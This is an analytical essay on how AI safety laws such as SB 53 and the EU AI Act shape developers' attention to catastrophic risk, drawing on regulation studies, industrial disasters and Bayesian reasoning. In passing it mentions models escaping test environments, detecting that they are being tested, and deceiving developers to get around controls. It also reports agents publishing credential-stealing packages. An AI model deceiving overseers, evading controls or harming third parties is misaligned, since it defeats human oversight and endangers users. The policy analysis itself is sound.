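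Power supports this argument with examples but doesn't measure how anyone's working hours changed. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* makes a similar case about English universities, linking rankings by outside bodies to more defensive and legalistic management. Power also acknowledges the objection that primary and secondary risk may be the same thing for an organisation whose main asset is its reputation. This is partly true of AI developers. A developer that helped cause a disaster would lose its customers' trust, so protecting its reputation gives it some reason to prevent one, but less reason to look for dangers that nobody would trace back to it.

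### Procedures accepted as proof

A company may also stop looking for a danger because people accept its procedures as evidence that the danger is under control. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied this in US employment law in *When organizations rule* (2011). Employers introduced grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which came to symbolise compliance inside the companies. Lawyers and judges then began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. Once a court accepts a policy as proof, the employer has less legal reason to check whether the policy works.

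The researchers analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures. Deference was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when judges had to rule on features of an organisation that they couldn't observe. The study measured what judges wrote, so it doesn't show how much discrimination the procedures prevented.

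AI safety fits the second of these conditions well. A judge can read a safety framework but can't easily tell whether the tests behind it would have detected a dangerous capability. SB 53 also penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, which directs a court's attention to the document. But potential victims of an AI accident could include large companies and state governments, which have far more power than a dismissed employee. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack cites OpenAI's internal policies as evidence of promises the company allegedly broke. Courts haven't yet decided whether a framework will protect AI developers from liability or expose them to it.

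### A fine understood as a price

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested how a small fine affects behaviour in a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. The contract with parents didn't mention lateness.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. These six centres added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The other four centres were the control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted late pickups for another four weeks.

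| Late pickups per centre per week, on average | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups in the six centres rose for three or four weeks, then settled at roughly double the original level and stayed there after the fine ended. The control group showed no significant change.

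Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have excluded their child. They took the fine to mean that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced, and they still believed this after the centre dropped the fine. The second is that the fine changed the social norm. Parents had seen a teacher who waited as generous and had tried not to exploit her. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to pay for it as often as they wanted.

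The experiment offers only limited guidance on AI developers. Lateness is a mild offence, and parents knew the centre would always notice it, whereas a developer can hide a breach of its framework much more easily. The researchers also think a large enough fine would have worked, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover isn't small. Still, a developer might start to treat SB 53's fines as the price of breaking its duties to disclose and to keep its commitments, even though the law doesn't put a price on killing people. Suppose a safety team wants another week for a test that the framework promises, and the release is worth $100 million a day in revenue. Before the law, managers might have seen skipping the test as a betrayal of a public promise, but now someone can point out that the fine is at most $1 million.

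The explanation based on information applies to AI developers only if they believe the fine is the worst that can happen. Few could believe this after 2026, when California sued OpenAI under older statutes and the US Commerce Department's export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models. The explanation based on norms is harder to dismiss because it concerns how employees think about a promise. A researcher who once kept the promise as a matter of conscience could come to see it as the legal department's responsibility.

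### Records that nobody wants to write

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other, a process called discovery. This gives employees a reason not to write down what they fear. If an engineer writes that a model could help to kill thousands of people and it later does, the victims' lawyers can use the note to show that the company knew. The company's lawyers therefore ask for milder wording, or the engineer raises the concern in conversation and leaves no record. The risk register then describes the danger too mildly, and an executive who relies on it will underestimate it. Power describes much the same outcome without discussing discovery, saying that the rules push frank opinion "underground" or make people express it in code, surrounded by disclaimers.

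A 2008 General Motors presentation advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" when writing about vehicle safety. US regulators made it public in 2014, when they penalised the company for its slow response to faulty ignition switches. The company's own investigation, led by the lawyer Anton Valukas, found that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

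Companies can protect some documents through attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so sending a test result to a lawyer doesn't make the result privileged. A developer might still have its lawyers commission the most sensitive risk assessments. Those assessments could then be franker, but fewer people in the company would see them.

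The law can also make records more complete. Levine (2012), in testimony to a US House subcommittee titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gives an example from the workplace safety agency OSHA. In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The fines made it expensive to leave an injury out, and SB 53 does something similar for critical safety incidents. But a risk register, unlike an injury log, also contains opinions about what might happen, and no regulator can easily prove that an employee had a worry and failed to write it down.

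### An oil refinery and an airliner

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The explosion followed a massive release of hydrocarbons as workers restarted a processing unit, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined the company's safety culture. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns the release of dangerous materials.

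BP had improved its personal safety record, but the panel found, in a passage Izundu quotes, that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance". Injuries such as falls are frequent enough for a company to count each month and see a trend. A refinery may operate for decades without a major explosion, so years without one are weak evidence of how close it is. The panel warned that such a period can make people complacent.

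OSHA, like the company, relied on injury rates, which did not reflect the larger danger. It made only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, although fatal accidents occurred there between 1985 and 2005, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. An investigator from the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, explained that OSHA concentrated on sites with high injury rates.

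Texas City is good evidence that an easily measured risk can hide a major one, but weaker evidence that compliance work was to blame. In EHS Today's *CSB*, Carolyn Merritt, chair of the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP was fixated on injury rates as its measure of risk, but also that its executives had challenged refineries in 2004 to cut their budgets by another 25%. She agreed that the report's conclusions came down to continued cost-cutting despite repeated warnings. The board wanted BP to adopt new safety indicators, but it also thought the refinery needed more regulation, and recommended more inspections and stronger enforcement.

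An AI developer could make BP's mistake with its own statistics. People constantly try to get chatbots to produce insults or advice on minor crimes, and a company can chart how often they succeed. If the rate falls every month, executives may conclude that the models are getting safer, even though the chart doesn't measure whether an unreleased model could escape from a test environment.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer example of a company meeting the formal requirements while a hazard remained. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, and flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examined how the US aviation regulator, the FAA, came to approve the plane. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults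 Boeing and FAA failures*, committee chair Peter DeFazio found it "mind-boggling" that Boeing and the FAA had both concluded that the certification complied with the rules.

Boeing could point to a certificate produced by a process the regulator had accepted, which resembles what Edelman and colleagues found in court opinions. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors from the committee's report: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among people who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. One faulty assumption was that pilots who didn't know about MCAS could cope if it malfunctioned.

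Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to limit costs and stay on schedule. The certificate probably made it easier for managers to stop asking questions they already had commercial reasons to avoid. This is more plausible than the explanation that engineers missed the hazard because they were too busy with compliance, since none of the factors above is an excess of paperwork. AI developers also race their competitors, and they could use a completed framework to avoid similar questions.

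### Two kinds of climate risk

Companies that report on climate change already separate legal risk from physical risk. The 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international body, distinguish transition risks, such as new carbon rules, from physical risks, such as floods and heat. A company that follows these categories can't complete the physical risk section by writing only about regulation. An AI company's risk register could separate compliance risk from safety risk in the same way.

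*Firm-Level Climate Change Exposure* (Sautner, van Lent, Vilkov and Zhang, 2023) measured how much attention each kind of climate risk gets in earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors and analysts. An algorithm searched transcripts from more than 10,000 companies in 34 countries for word combinations linked to climate-related opportunities, regulation and physical damage. Physical damage came up much less than regulation, and both came up less than opportunities.

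This could be a sign of crowding out, but other explanations are at least as likely. Analysts ask about the next few quarters, and a carbon tax can arrive sooner than a rise in sea level. Some companies also face strict rules and little danger from storms. To show crowding out, a researcher would have to find that a company discussed physical damage less after a new rule made it discuss regulation more. At least some of the talk accompanied real changes, since the study also found that companies that discussed climate change more in their calls later created more jobs in green technologies and filed more green patents.

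In the climate categories, physical risk usually means damage to the company, such as a flooded factory, and leaves out the damage that the company's emissions do to other people. This omission matters more for AI. A developer that copied the categories might list "legal risk" and "model risk" and still count only its own losses under both.

### What happened when inspectors came

The strongest evidence against crowding out comes from workplace safety inspections in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected, and found that inspections reduced injuries. If rules mainly produced paperwork,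 the inspected firms should have had about as many injuries as the others, or more.

Levine reports that annual injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group and that the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both results were statistically significant, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no significant effect on employment, payroll, sales or credit ratings. By 2006, about 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had gone out of business, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

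Random selection matters because many inspections follow a recent accident or a safety complaint. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspection can appear to work when it has done nothing. The researchers also counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, instead of using the injury logs that OSHA requires, because an inspection often makes a firm keep fuller logs. Comparisons of AI incident counts before and after SB 53 will have the same problem, since a rise could mean more danger or better reporting.

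Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list it had chosen from, so they picked comparison firms of the same industry, region and approximate size. Because the study was not fully randomised, the US Department of Labor rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate in a review. The Department is still confident that inspections explain at least part of the improvement.

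Later research supports a benefit from inspections but makes its size less certain. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a true randomised study by the same researchers, covering 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme from 2001 to 2010. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls it suggestive but "not yet strong evidence". Inspectors visited only about 80% of the selected workplaces and later visited some that had not been selected, so the 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection.

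The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compares workplaces just above and just below an injury-rate cutoff, above which OSHA was much more likely to inspect. It estimates that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers. Levine acknowledges that several older studies found no effect, although none of them used random selection.

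The federal programme aimed its inspections at workplaces with high injury rates, the same priority that left OSHA paying little attention to process safety in Texas City, so inspections can reduce ordinary injuries and still miss a major hazard. The inspection studies show that enforcement can change what a company does, but not that it can prevent a rare catastrophe, and AI laws are mostly about major hazards. Another difference is that Cal/OSHA inspectors visited workplaces, while SB 53 relies mainly on documents that developers write about themselves.

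### How a law can pay for safety work

Inspections can help partly because they make managers deal with problems that their staff may already know about. A legal duty could do the same inside an AI company. Suppose the head of safety asks for $20 million a year to test models more thoroughly. Suppose also, as in the earlier invented example, that the company has a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost it $1 billion. If the tests halved that chance, they would save the company an expected $2.5 million a year, so a finance department that looked only at the company's own losses would refuse.

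Now suppose the EU AI Act requires the tests, and running them reduces the chance of a $1.5 billion fine from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is $60 million, so the finance department approves the budget. Scoring by expected cost still undervalues the harm to outsiders, but in this case the fine is large enough to justify the tests.

The fine only helps if the company can't avoid it more cheaply. If a $1 million set of documents would also reduce the chance of a fine to 1%, the finance department would buy the documents, and the safety team would again have to justify $20 million with $2.5 million of expected savings. It might even lose a few researchers to writing the documents. The same fine can therefore increase or reduce the safety team's resources, depending on how easily a regulator can tell real tests from a description of tests.

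A legal requirement can also give safety staff more authority. A safety researcher who wants to delay a release has to persuade managers who are losing revenue every day. If the law requires a risk assessment before release, the researcher can reply that releasing without one would be illegal. The general counsel, who may know little about pathogens, then has a reason to support the researcher. SB 53's anonymous reporting channel also lets a worried employee raise concerns without going through an uninterested manager.

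Even Power reports that risk managers gained attention. Companies created chief risk officers, and risk management moved out of the back office and into business strategy. He thinks regulation encouraged this growth, and he accepts that the claimed benefits have considerable support. He objects to how organisations used the additional attention.

### When each effect is more likely

A rule is most likely to draw attention away from a danger when a company can comply without learning anything about that danger. SB 53 requires a company to have a framework, which does little to prevent this. The EU AI Act does more by requiring the company to evaluate its models, but the company could choose easy tests, and a regulator without technical staff might accept them.

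It also matters who prepares the filings. If a developer hires compliance staff, its researchers remain free to test models, but the new staff may not understand the test results. If the researchers prepare the filings themselves, they understand the results but have less time for testing. Small safety teams would probably lose the largest share of their time, because they must prepare as many documents as large teams.

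Outside checks are more likely to help compliance work reinforce attention to the danger if inspectors and auditors look at the danger itself. An inspector who examines a machine can find a missing guard, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework may learn only that it did, which is weak evidence of safety if the framework is undemanding. Regulators can encourage candour by keeping incident reports confidential, as California does, and by punishing companies more for withholding bad news than for reporting it. Keeping reports from the public doesn't necessarily protect a company's internal records from discovery in a lawsuit, so companies would still have some incentive to write less.

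A factory with several injuries a year soon finds out whether a new safety procedure works. An AI developer can't wait for catastrophes to find out whether its framework works, so it needs other evidence, such as near misses or exercises in which testers try to defeat its safeguards. A rule that required this evidence would direct attention to the danger more reliably than SB 53's incident reports, which leave out many near misses.

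### Evidence from AI companies

No published study seems to directly measure crowding out at an AI company. Such a study would need to show how safety staff divided their time before and after the laws took effect, or whether researchers moved from a hazard the laws don't mention to one they do. This information is in companies' budgets and staff records, which outsiders don't have.

The public record offers weak evidence for both answers. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was more about the wording of OpenAI's framework than the state of its safeguards, which suggests that people were paying less attention to the danger and more to the text. But OpenAI later relied on its voluntary framework for its decision about Astra, when it also had a legal one. Anthropic also kept its voluntary policy after writing a framework for SB 53, though a company interested only in compliance could have dropped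 it.

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the laws. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might have been just as legalistic if OpenAI had broken only a public promise, and safety staff might have had less influence over Astra if no regulator had been watching. A better test would be to compare hazards within one company. Harmful manipulation is in the EU code but not in SB 53, so signing the code gives a developer a legal reason to work on it that SB 53 alone does not. The code would have added to safety work if signatories put new researchers on manipulation, but not if they moved researchers from other dangers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or only added a section to a document.

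## What does a new law tell a company about catastrophic risk?

A new law can change how a company divides its attention. It may also give the company reason to revise its estimate of a danger, since legislators might know something the company doesn't. The passage of an AI safety law is fairly weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because legislators copy one another's bills and get much of their information from developers. The information regulators get once the law is in force can be much stronger evidence, but little of it currently reaches other developers.

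### Three messages in one law

A developer could conclude from a new safety law that the danger is larger than it believed, that the public will tolerate less of that danger, or that competitors will now face controls. These conclusions affect different fields of the risk register, and a law can support one without supporting the others.

In *The Expressive Powers of Law*, McAdams distinguishes what a law signals about a danger from what it signals about public attitudes. Anti-smoking laws, for example, signal both that lawmakers recognise the health risks and that the public disapproves of smoking. A new AI law might reflect only a change in attitudes, since voters could turn against AI after a frightening news story even if nobody had learned anything new about the models. The developer should then expect to face more lawsuits and lose more customers after an accident, but it has no reason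 to think an accident has become more likely.

Surveys measure public attitudes more directly than laws do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. A law also shows that politicians thought the worry was worth acting on. It may also change attitudes inside a company. Nadler (2017) argues that law influences people mainly by shaping the values of their groups, rather than by shaping each person's attitudes independently. Colleagues might take a safety researcher's concern more seriously after a legislature has endorsed it.

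The law is a control on a company's competitors too. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, describes this use of law as the way out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting corners although both would be better off if neither did. A developer can learn most of what it needs to know about this control from the statute's text, without guessing what legislators believed. But SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so a competitor's new controls may be weak.

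A law can move a company's inherent and residual risk scores in opposite directions. If a developer concludes that the danger is larger than it thought, it should raise the inherent score for a serious accident somewhere in the industry. If it also expects competitors to run more tests, it should account for those tests in the residual score, which might fall.

### How a legislature could know more than its members

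The argument that a law is evidence of danger comes from *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law* (Dharmapala and McAdams, 2003). They argue that a legislature can reach a better decision than any one member would by combining what its members separately know. Citizens can then learn from the result, even if each legislator knows no more than they do. In their example, a smoker who sees a public smoking ban pass may conclude that second-hand smoke is more harmful than she thought, and smoke less around others even if nobody enforces the ban.

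Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a group's majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely than not to judge correctly and the members judge independently (List and Pettit, 2003, *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*). If each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

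How much a company can learn from a majority vote depends mostly on whether the legislators judge independently. Suppose all 101 members of a legislature follow the same expert, who is right 60% of the time. Their majority is then also right 60% of the time, so the 101 votes contain no more information than one.

The other condition is also doubtful for AI. Legislators vote on whether to pass a particular bill, not on whether frontier models are dangerous, and may support a bill because it is cheap or because the party leadership wants it. Paul Edelman, in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, accepts the mathematics but shows that the theorem's legal meaning depends on how one interprets "more likely than not" to be correct. Dharmapala and McAdams don't assume that every vote is sincere; they extend their model to lobbying and to legislators who vote strategically or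 to take a public position.

A frontier developer also differs from the citizens in this theory, such as smokers, because it can investigate the risk itself, using test results, internal logs and the model. It can therefore learn something new from a law only if legislators drew on information it lacks, such as a competitor's accident, a whistleblower's account or advice from the security services.

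### What the update looks like in numbers

In this invented example, a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its models pose a serious danger. It also believes there is a 60% chance that legislators would pass a certain law if the danger is serious and a 40% chance if it isn't, which makes the law 1.5 times as likely in the first case.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 1.5 changes those odds to 1.5 to 9, so the new probability is 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 14.3%.

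| What the developer has seen | Estimated chance that the danger is serious |
|---|---|
| No law | 10% |
| One law | 14.3% |
| Three laws, passed independently | 27.3% |
| Three laws, the later two mostly copied (ratio of 1.1 each) | 16.8% |
| Three laws, the later two entirely copied | 14.3% |

If three laws are independent, the developer multiplies its odds that the danger is serious by 1.5 for each law. If the second and third legislatures would have copied the first whether or not the danger was serious, their laws add no evidence about the danger.

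The laws on frontier AI look much more like copies of one another than independent judgements. CSIS finds that states drew on one another's bills, which grew more alike, and suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill. The same few companies and many of the same advocacy groups commented on all of them. Some of the experts also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's earlier bill SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups.

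*The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking* argues that the theorem has little or no role where judges deliberate together and expect their decisions to set precedents. Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) summarises an argument that a split verdict can be better evidence of guilt than a unanimous one, because dissent shows that the jurors weren't just following each other. By the same reasoning, a fourth state law that repeats SB 53 should hardly change a developer's estimate of the risk. The EU's rules deserve somewhat more weight, since they cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American laws.

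Even if a developer fully updates its risk estimate in response to one law, its risk register may not change. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is 4% if the danger is serious and 0.1% if it isn't. One law then raises the developer's overall estimate from 0.49% a year to 0.66%. If the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, the expected harm rises from 4.9 deaths a year to 6.6. The score stays the same because both annual probabilities fall in the lowest band of COSO's example scale.

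If a new law raises a company's estimate of the risk, a failed bill should lower it. In this example, the bill has a 40% chance of failing if the danger is serious and a 60% chance if it isn't, so its failure should lower the estimated probability of serious danger from 10% to 6.9%. A company can't consistently count every new law as a warning and ignore every bill that fails.

### The veto of SB 1047

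In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A developer that looked only at the veto would have lowered its estimate of the danger.

The veto message gives little support for doing so. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. But he agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. On its face, the message is a judgement about the bill's design, and Newsom would have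 been almost as likely to write it whether or not the danger was serious.

A governor's stated reasons may differ from his real ones. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly opposed the bill. If Newsom mainly wanted to keep an important industry happy, his veto is even weaker evidence about the danger. The veto did not reassure the bill's supporters. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release.

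A year later Newsom signed SB 53. The evidence of danger had become somewhat stronger by then, but the bill was also much less demanding than SB 1047. It put no duties on the operators of computing clusters and dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Legislators will often pass an undemanding law even if they think the danger is fairly unlikely, so its passage is weaker evidence of what they believe than the passage of a demanding one.

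### The experts' report

Between the two bills, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier AI, and the group published its report in June 2025. A company that wants to know what California learned about the danger can read this report instead of inferring it from a vote.

The report doesn't help a developer much in estimating catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, but say experts disagree on how probable this is. They don't give their own probability or argue for or against any particular bill. Because the existing evidence is limited, they recommend policies that would generate more. A legislature that followed this advice might pass a disclosure law because it didn't know how large the danger was, rather than because it had concluded that the danger was large.

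A company could also count the same evidence twice. According to the report, evidence of danger from weapons and loss of control had grown since its March 2025 draft, and much of that evidence came from what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their own models. If OpenAI raised its risk estimate because of a law based partly on its own test results, it would be using those results a second time. A smaller developer that had run no such tests could learn much more from the report.

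### What the industry would accept

Lobbying makes a law harder to interpret, but doesn't always make it weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. If legislators pass a bill despite strong opposition from rich companies, they probably have a good reason, whether real danger or public anger. If the companies support the bill, it may pass because it costs them little or burdens new competitors.

The laws that passed stayed close to industry practice, partly because stricter provisions were dropped before passage. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in New York, but legislators removed the ban. CSIS thinks such provisions were probably dropped because of industry opposition and concern that they were too burdensome. A final law therefore contains what its supporters could get passed, which may be far less than they thought the danger justified.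 Developers have reason to be equally careful about taking a mild law as a sign that the risk is low and taking its passage as a sign that the risk is high.

### What comes to light after a law passes

The vote on a new law shows a frontier developer what legislators decided, but the developer usually learns more useful information from reporting and enforcement. Incident reports describe things that models did, and both reporting and enforcement can reveal facts about competitors' models that the developer could not discover by itself. McAdams's book has separate chapters on the two sources of information, one called *Legislation as Information* and another on what enforcement reveals.

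Suppose California's first annual summary of incidents showed that several models had deceived their developers to get around controls, and that such a summary would be five times as likely if the danger were serious as if it were not. The developer's estimate of the chance that the danger is serious would rise from 10% to 35.7%. Three independent laws, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise it less.

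Few facts about incidents currently reach other developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its related recommendations for California describe the gaps. California officials can share a report with the federal government and certain state bodies, but SB 53 doesn't let them share it with other developers exposed to the same failure. Those developers see only the annual summary. The initial report needs only a "short and plain" description, and the state can't use SB 53 to demand an investigation. The institute recommends that the state investigate incidents and send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability.

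Developers also partly decide which incidents regulators hear about. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference, since the AI Act defines serious incidents in terms of finished AI systems, not the models inside them. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though a detailed report of a failure is still hard to dismiss.

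A company can also learn about risk from regulators' questions. When the AI Office asks a developer how it monitors a model after release, the developer learns what officials are worried about and may find that it has no good answer. How much it learns about the danger depends on why officials asked. OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about the hacks that prompted the AI Office's questions to them in August 2026, but a third developer that heard about those questions had more reason to check whether its own agents could do the same. A developer would learn very little about the danger from a standard questionnaire sent to every company.

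### Should a company trust its own tests instead?

The strongest case for ignoring laws as evidence is that a developer's own tests are better evidence. They measure its current models, while a law reflects what legislators heard a year or two earlier about older ones. Nobody can measure the ratio of 1.5, so a manager could choose 3 to get a larger safety budget or 1 to get a faster release. Anything useful in the testimony is usually public, so the safety team can update on the facts directly, and on this view the legislature's vote adds only political considerations.

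A new law seems to be weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than a good safety test. Suppose a developer's test would miss a serious danger 19% of the time and correctly clear a safe model 95% of the time. A clean result is then five times as likely if the danger isn't serious, so it lowers a 10% estimate of serious danger to 2.2%. If a new law is 1.5 times as likely when the danger is serious, its passage raises that estimate to only 3.2%.

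But this depends on how well the developer knows its own test. If the test would actually miss a serious danger half the time, the clean result lowers the estimate only to 5.5%. A developer may not know which of these two tests it has, because AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and because models can often detect that they are being tested. The test environment can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack.

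Developers also have a financial interest in their test results. The people who choose the tests work for managers who want to release the model, and they can stop testing once they have a result that permits release. Tobacco companies are the usual cautionary example, since they publicly stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was. Because the companies had the better information and didn't share it, the example supports outside checks on what companies publish more than it supports the idea that legislators know better.

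The reply is therefore a reason to ask whether the company has a good test for each danger the law names, but not a reason to give a legislature's vote much weight against such a test. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A developer without such a test has no results to weigh against the legislators' judgement.

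## How do companies read deregulation?

A company that revises its estimate of a danger when a law passes must also decide what to do when a government weakens a law. The change may mean smaller penalties for the company, fewer controls on its competitors, or a danger smaller than legislators once thought. Penalties can fall while the danger grows, and a company can learn little about the danger from most recent AI deregulation, because governments have justified it mainly by cost and competition.

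The best public evidence of how a company responds to deregulation is a safety policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic said the political climate was part of the reason.

### Lower penalties, higher risk

Suppose a law makes five developers test their models for a dangerous capability, and each then has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe (all numbers here are invented). After legislators repeal the law, three developers keep testing, but two stop, and the chance for each of those two rises to 0.4% a year. A developer that keeps testing should change its risk register as follows.

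| Entry | Yearly chance with the law | Yearly chance after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for breaking the law | 5% | None |
| Catastrophe from the developer's own model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe from a competitor's model | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A lawyer who looks only at the penalty will report an improvement, but the chance of a competitor causing a catastrophe has more than doubled, even though the careful developer changed nothing. The developer's managers may also want to stop testing, since two competitors can now release models sooner. Repeal might not restore the habits companies had before the law. In the Haifa day-care experiment, parents kept coming late after the fine ended.

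Repeal is a reason to lower estimates of catastrophe only if it reflects reassuring news about the models. As with a new law, a developer can ask how likely the repeal was with and without a serious danger. A new government that promised to repeal the law will probably do so whatever the danger. If the chance of repeal was 95% with a serious danger and 97% without one, a 10% estimate of serious danger falls only to 9.8%. If legislators instead acted after a two-year inquiry into test results, and repeal was four times as likely without a serious danger, the estimate falls to 2.7%.

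### The end of the Biden order

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* lists the requirements that ended, including one that developers of the most powerful systems share their safety test results with the federal government.

The end of a reporting duty slightly reduced developers' legal exposure, but it also weakened controls on the industry because federal officials were no longer guaranteed to see every large developer's results. Voluntary agreements have since restored part of that access. According to CSIS, five developers have agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But a company can leave such an agreement, perhaps just when its results are worst.

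Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order was poor evidence that Biden's officials had exaggerated the danger. Three days later, Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration's action plan of July 2025 criticized "red tape" but also called for "constant vigilance" about misuse and emerging risks. Both documents give a reason to prefer fewer rules, but neither gives a new estimate of how dangerous the models are.

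The administration was discussing compulsory reviews of AI models fifteen months after the revocation, which also counts against reading the revocation as reassurance. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only after "they've been proven safe". The order Trump issued in June made the review process voluntary.

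### Attempts to override the states

Preemption, in which federal law overrides US state law, could weaken more rules than the revocation did, but Congress has not enacted it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

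On 11 December 2025 Trump tried another approach, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override existing and future state laws. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group responded that the commission has no such authority.

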